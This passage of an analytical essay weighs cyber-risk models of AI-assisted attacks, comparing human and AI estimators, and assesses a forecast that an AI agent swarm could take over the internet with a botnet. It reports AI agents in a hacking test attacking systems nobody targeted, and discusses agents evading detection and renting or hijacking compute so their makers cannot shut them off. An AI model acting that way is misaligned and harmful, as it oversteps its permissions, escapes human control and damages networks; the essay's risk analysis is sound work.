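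The two kinds of attack also differ in who gains from AI. Many individuals would probably release a worm if they could, so making worms easier to create brings in new attackers. Only a few states come close to being able to black out a third of the United States, and they mostly don't want to. An AI model that excelled at exploits but was mediocre at everything else would therefore greatly increase the danger from worms without much increasing the danger to the grid. A model that was good at everything would reduce this difference.

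### Nine scenarios and two kinds of estimator

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware from an OC3 group and disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group. For each kind, the team first used past cases and threat reports to estimate the yearly damage with little or no AI. They then asked how AI would change each of the four factors in their formula, including the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack.

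The risk models' damage estimates depend on how well AI models score on two benchmarks. Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software in which people had earned rewards for finding flaws. Estimators judged how much an AI model that could solve a given task would help a real attacker. A simulation then drew values from the ranges they gave thousands of times to produce a range for total damage.

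The AI models of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but not in the other two. That could happen if AI didn't help with the step that limits those attacks, or if it brought in more attackers who succeeded less often. Estimated risk was significantly higher still with AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase.

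Because the models multiply four factors, damage can easily grow more than proportionally. If AI raises each factor by half, total damage rises about fivefold. But the chance of success can't exceed 100 per cent, so for very capable attackers any further growth has to come from the other three factors. The human experts differed most about those three, and their differences grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The models' estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable attackers, which matter most for forecasts.

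The benchmarks also have a maximum score. Once an AI model can do every task, a much better model gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios in a Delphi study, answering once before and once after a discussion. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken a lot of experts' time, so the team also had AI models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

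The AI estimators mostly agreed with the humans about chances of success, but they often estimated that AI would have a much smaller effect on quantities such as the number of attackers. Even small differences compound, because these quantities are multiplied together to get total damage. If a human estimates that AI will double the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success, total damage rises eightfold, whereas it rises only 3.4-fold if an AI estimator puts each increase at half. The gap between human and AI estimates was larger for harder tasks. The AI estimators were also more certain than the humans, especially about very capable AI.

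It isn't clear whether the human experts or the AI estimators were right, because there are no outcomes to compare their estimates with. The AI estimators may be less prone to exaggerate, or they may stay too close to familiar numbers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

### A swarm that takes over the internet

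Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a far more alarming forecast without a model of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". This could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

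The forecast starts from the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei acknowledges did minimal economic damage. Amodei imagines a later swarm that is more capable but just as prone to attack targets nobody asked it to. The short timetable comes from the claim that AI progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer of 2026, because AI now does much of the work of building better AI.

Amodei doesn't spell out some further conditions. The swarm would have to break into many different kinds of system, find enough computing power to keep running, and withstand defenders' attempts to remove it. It would then have to use its access to do very serious damage.

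Existing botnets are tiny compared with the internet, which connects billions of devices. According to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, police in the United States, Germany and Canada acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total. Most were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Ten years earlier, the Mirai botnet had infected 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak.

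The damage would also require disabling machines far more important than cameras. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine, while the Lloyd's worm scenarios come to about $2,800 or less per machine. To do $200 billion of damage, a swarm would have to disable about 12 million machines at the NotPetya figure or more than 70 million at the Lloyd's figure. Those numbers aren't absurd, since EternalBlue could have reached about 400 million machines before the patch, but an attacker would need an exploit at least as good as the best of 2017.

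Many security professionals thought Amodei's forecast implausible. Sabin (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so different, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel complained that Amodei hadn't shown how it would happen. Sabin also points out that the agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off.

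PHP2Shell supports the objection about varied systems. Very few of the millions of attempts are known to have succeeded, so even systems that run the same software can differ enough to stop an attack. A more capable swarm might have overcome these differences, as a few skilled companies did, so the case only shows how hard the problem was for the attackers of October 2026.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas a swarm needs AI models and computers to run them on. If the agents use a commercial model, its owner can watch them and cut them off, and if they use a downloaded one, someone has to pay for the computers. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), John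 Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the idea of such models copying themselves around the world "completely unrealistic", because the best ones need massive data centres and few places can host them.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Ortutay that agents could rent computers from a cloud company or hack their way onto more hardware, after which the company that built them couldn't switch them off. The hijacked machines also don't have to run an AI model. A few thousand agents could write ordinary malware and direct millions of devices that run only that malware, so computing power limits the number of agents much more than the size of the botnet. But if defenders then cut off the agents, what remained would be an ordinary botnet, which police know how to dismantle.

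Cost might not stop a determined group either. The hacker who used AI agents to attack 1,200 websites in September spent about $50 per company breached. At that rate, a million breaches would cost $50 million, less than 1 per cent of the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026. The cost per breach would surely rise as the easy victims ran out.

### A few suppliers, or every step at once

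A swarm wouldn't have to break into every network separately if it could break into the companies that supply them. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could do "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software providers. The CrowdStrike outage shows how many organizations a single supplier can affect, and the SolarWinds hack shows that attackers can get that kind of access.

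An outage like CrowdStrike's does $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion of damage, so it would take between 37 and 118 of them to reach $200 billion. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would do more harm per machine than a faulty update, so attacking a handful of suppliers might be enough to cause tens of billions of dollars in damage. To cause hundreds of billions, the swarm would probably also have to stop the victims from recovering.

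Another reply is that past attackers faced bottlenecks that a sufficiently capable swarm of AI agents wouldn't. In the worm model, giving individual hackers the exploit raises the chance of an attack from about 4 per cent to only about 6 per cent, but giving them the other skills as well raises it to about 25 per cent. In the grid study, attackers are short of people who can coordinate many operations. Agents that could write exploits, build the rest of the attack and coordinate with each other would remove all these limits at once, so the modest damage of past attacks would be a poor guide to the damage these agents could do.

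This is a good argument about AI that can do everything, but AI has hardly improved on at least one important step. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did almost no better than its predecessor at evading detection. A botnet meant to persist depends on evasion more than most attacks do. If defenders find and remove the agents as fast as they spread, better exploits only get the agents into more machines for a short time.

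An AI swarm acting on its own would also lack the restraint that keeps the most capable states from attacking. In Halstead and Righetti's model, those states have a 95 per cent chance of being able to build a destructive worm but only a 3 per cent chance of being willing. Suppose a swarm had a 10 per cent chance in a given year of becoming able to do $200 billion of damage, and a 20 per cent chance of trying if it could. The expected damage would be $4 billion a year, almost ten times the model's estimate for all human attackers without further AI progress.

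Those two percentages are only illustrations, and Amodei gives none. The second is especially hard to estimate. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face test, the newer Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, although its predecessor had often done so. This is evidence against the premise that the next swarm will behave as badly as the last. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI on risk, told Ortutay that the original incident was negligence, which better isolation could prevent. Neither point applies to criminals who release agents deliberately.

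Amodei's warning is plausible as a forecast that a botnet run by AI could grow far beyond anything on record. But too many things would have to go right for the attacker for one to take over the whole internet by September 2027. The figure of hundreds of billions of dollars has no probability attached, so it can't be compared with the other models' estimates.

### How much damage counts as catastrophic

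Halstead and Righetti found little agreement among lawmakers and AI companies on how large a risk should be before it triggers special precautions. The two figures they cite, from California's SB 53 and OpenAI's 2025 framework, differ by a factor of 100. Google DeepMind and Meta promised in 2025 to limit catastrophic cyber risks, but Anthropic's 2026 safety policy did not include cyber risk.

| Damage | Where the figure comes from | Past cyberattacks of roughly that size or more |
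|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | SB 53 | WannaCry, Change Healthcare, Jaguar Land Rover |
| $10 billion | GovAI's suggestion for grid attacks | NotPetya |
| $100 billion | OpenAI's 2025 framework | None |

Several attacks have passed the lowest figure, and some of them took little technical skill, so an AI model could help cause another without being especially capable. No attack has reached the highest figure, $100 billion, and even inflated estimates for the worms of 2003 and 2004 are below $70 billion. A company that waited for clear evidence that its model could help cause that much damage would therefore have no past attack to compare it with.

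The same gap in dollars can also correspond to very different gaps in attackers' skill. WannaCry did $1 billion to $4 billion of damage and might have done about $100 billion without its kill switch and a few other mistakes, so for worms the lowest and highest thresholds may require similar skill. For grid attacks, GovAI thinks even the step from $10 billion to $100 billion requires much more skill. A company that relied on the higher figure would get plenty of warning of a grid attack but perhaps almost none of a worm.

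Such thresholds also leave out how likely the damage is. A 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion attack and a 10 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack have the same expected cost, but only the first would meet the highest threshold. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers who set capability thresholds should consider expected costs over about 6 to 12 months.

A threshold for single incidents would also miss an increase in the number of ordinary attacks. If AI led to 1,000 attacks costing $500 million each, the total would be $500 billion, but no single attack would reach even California's figure.
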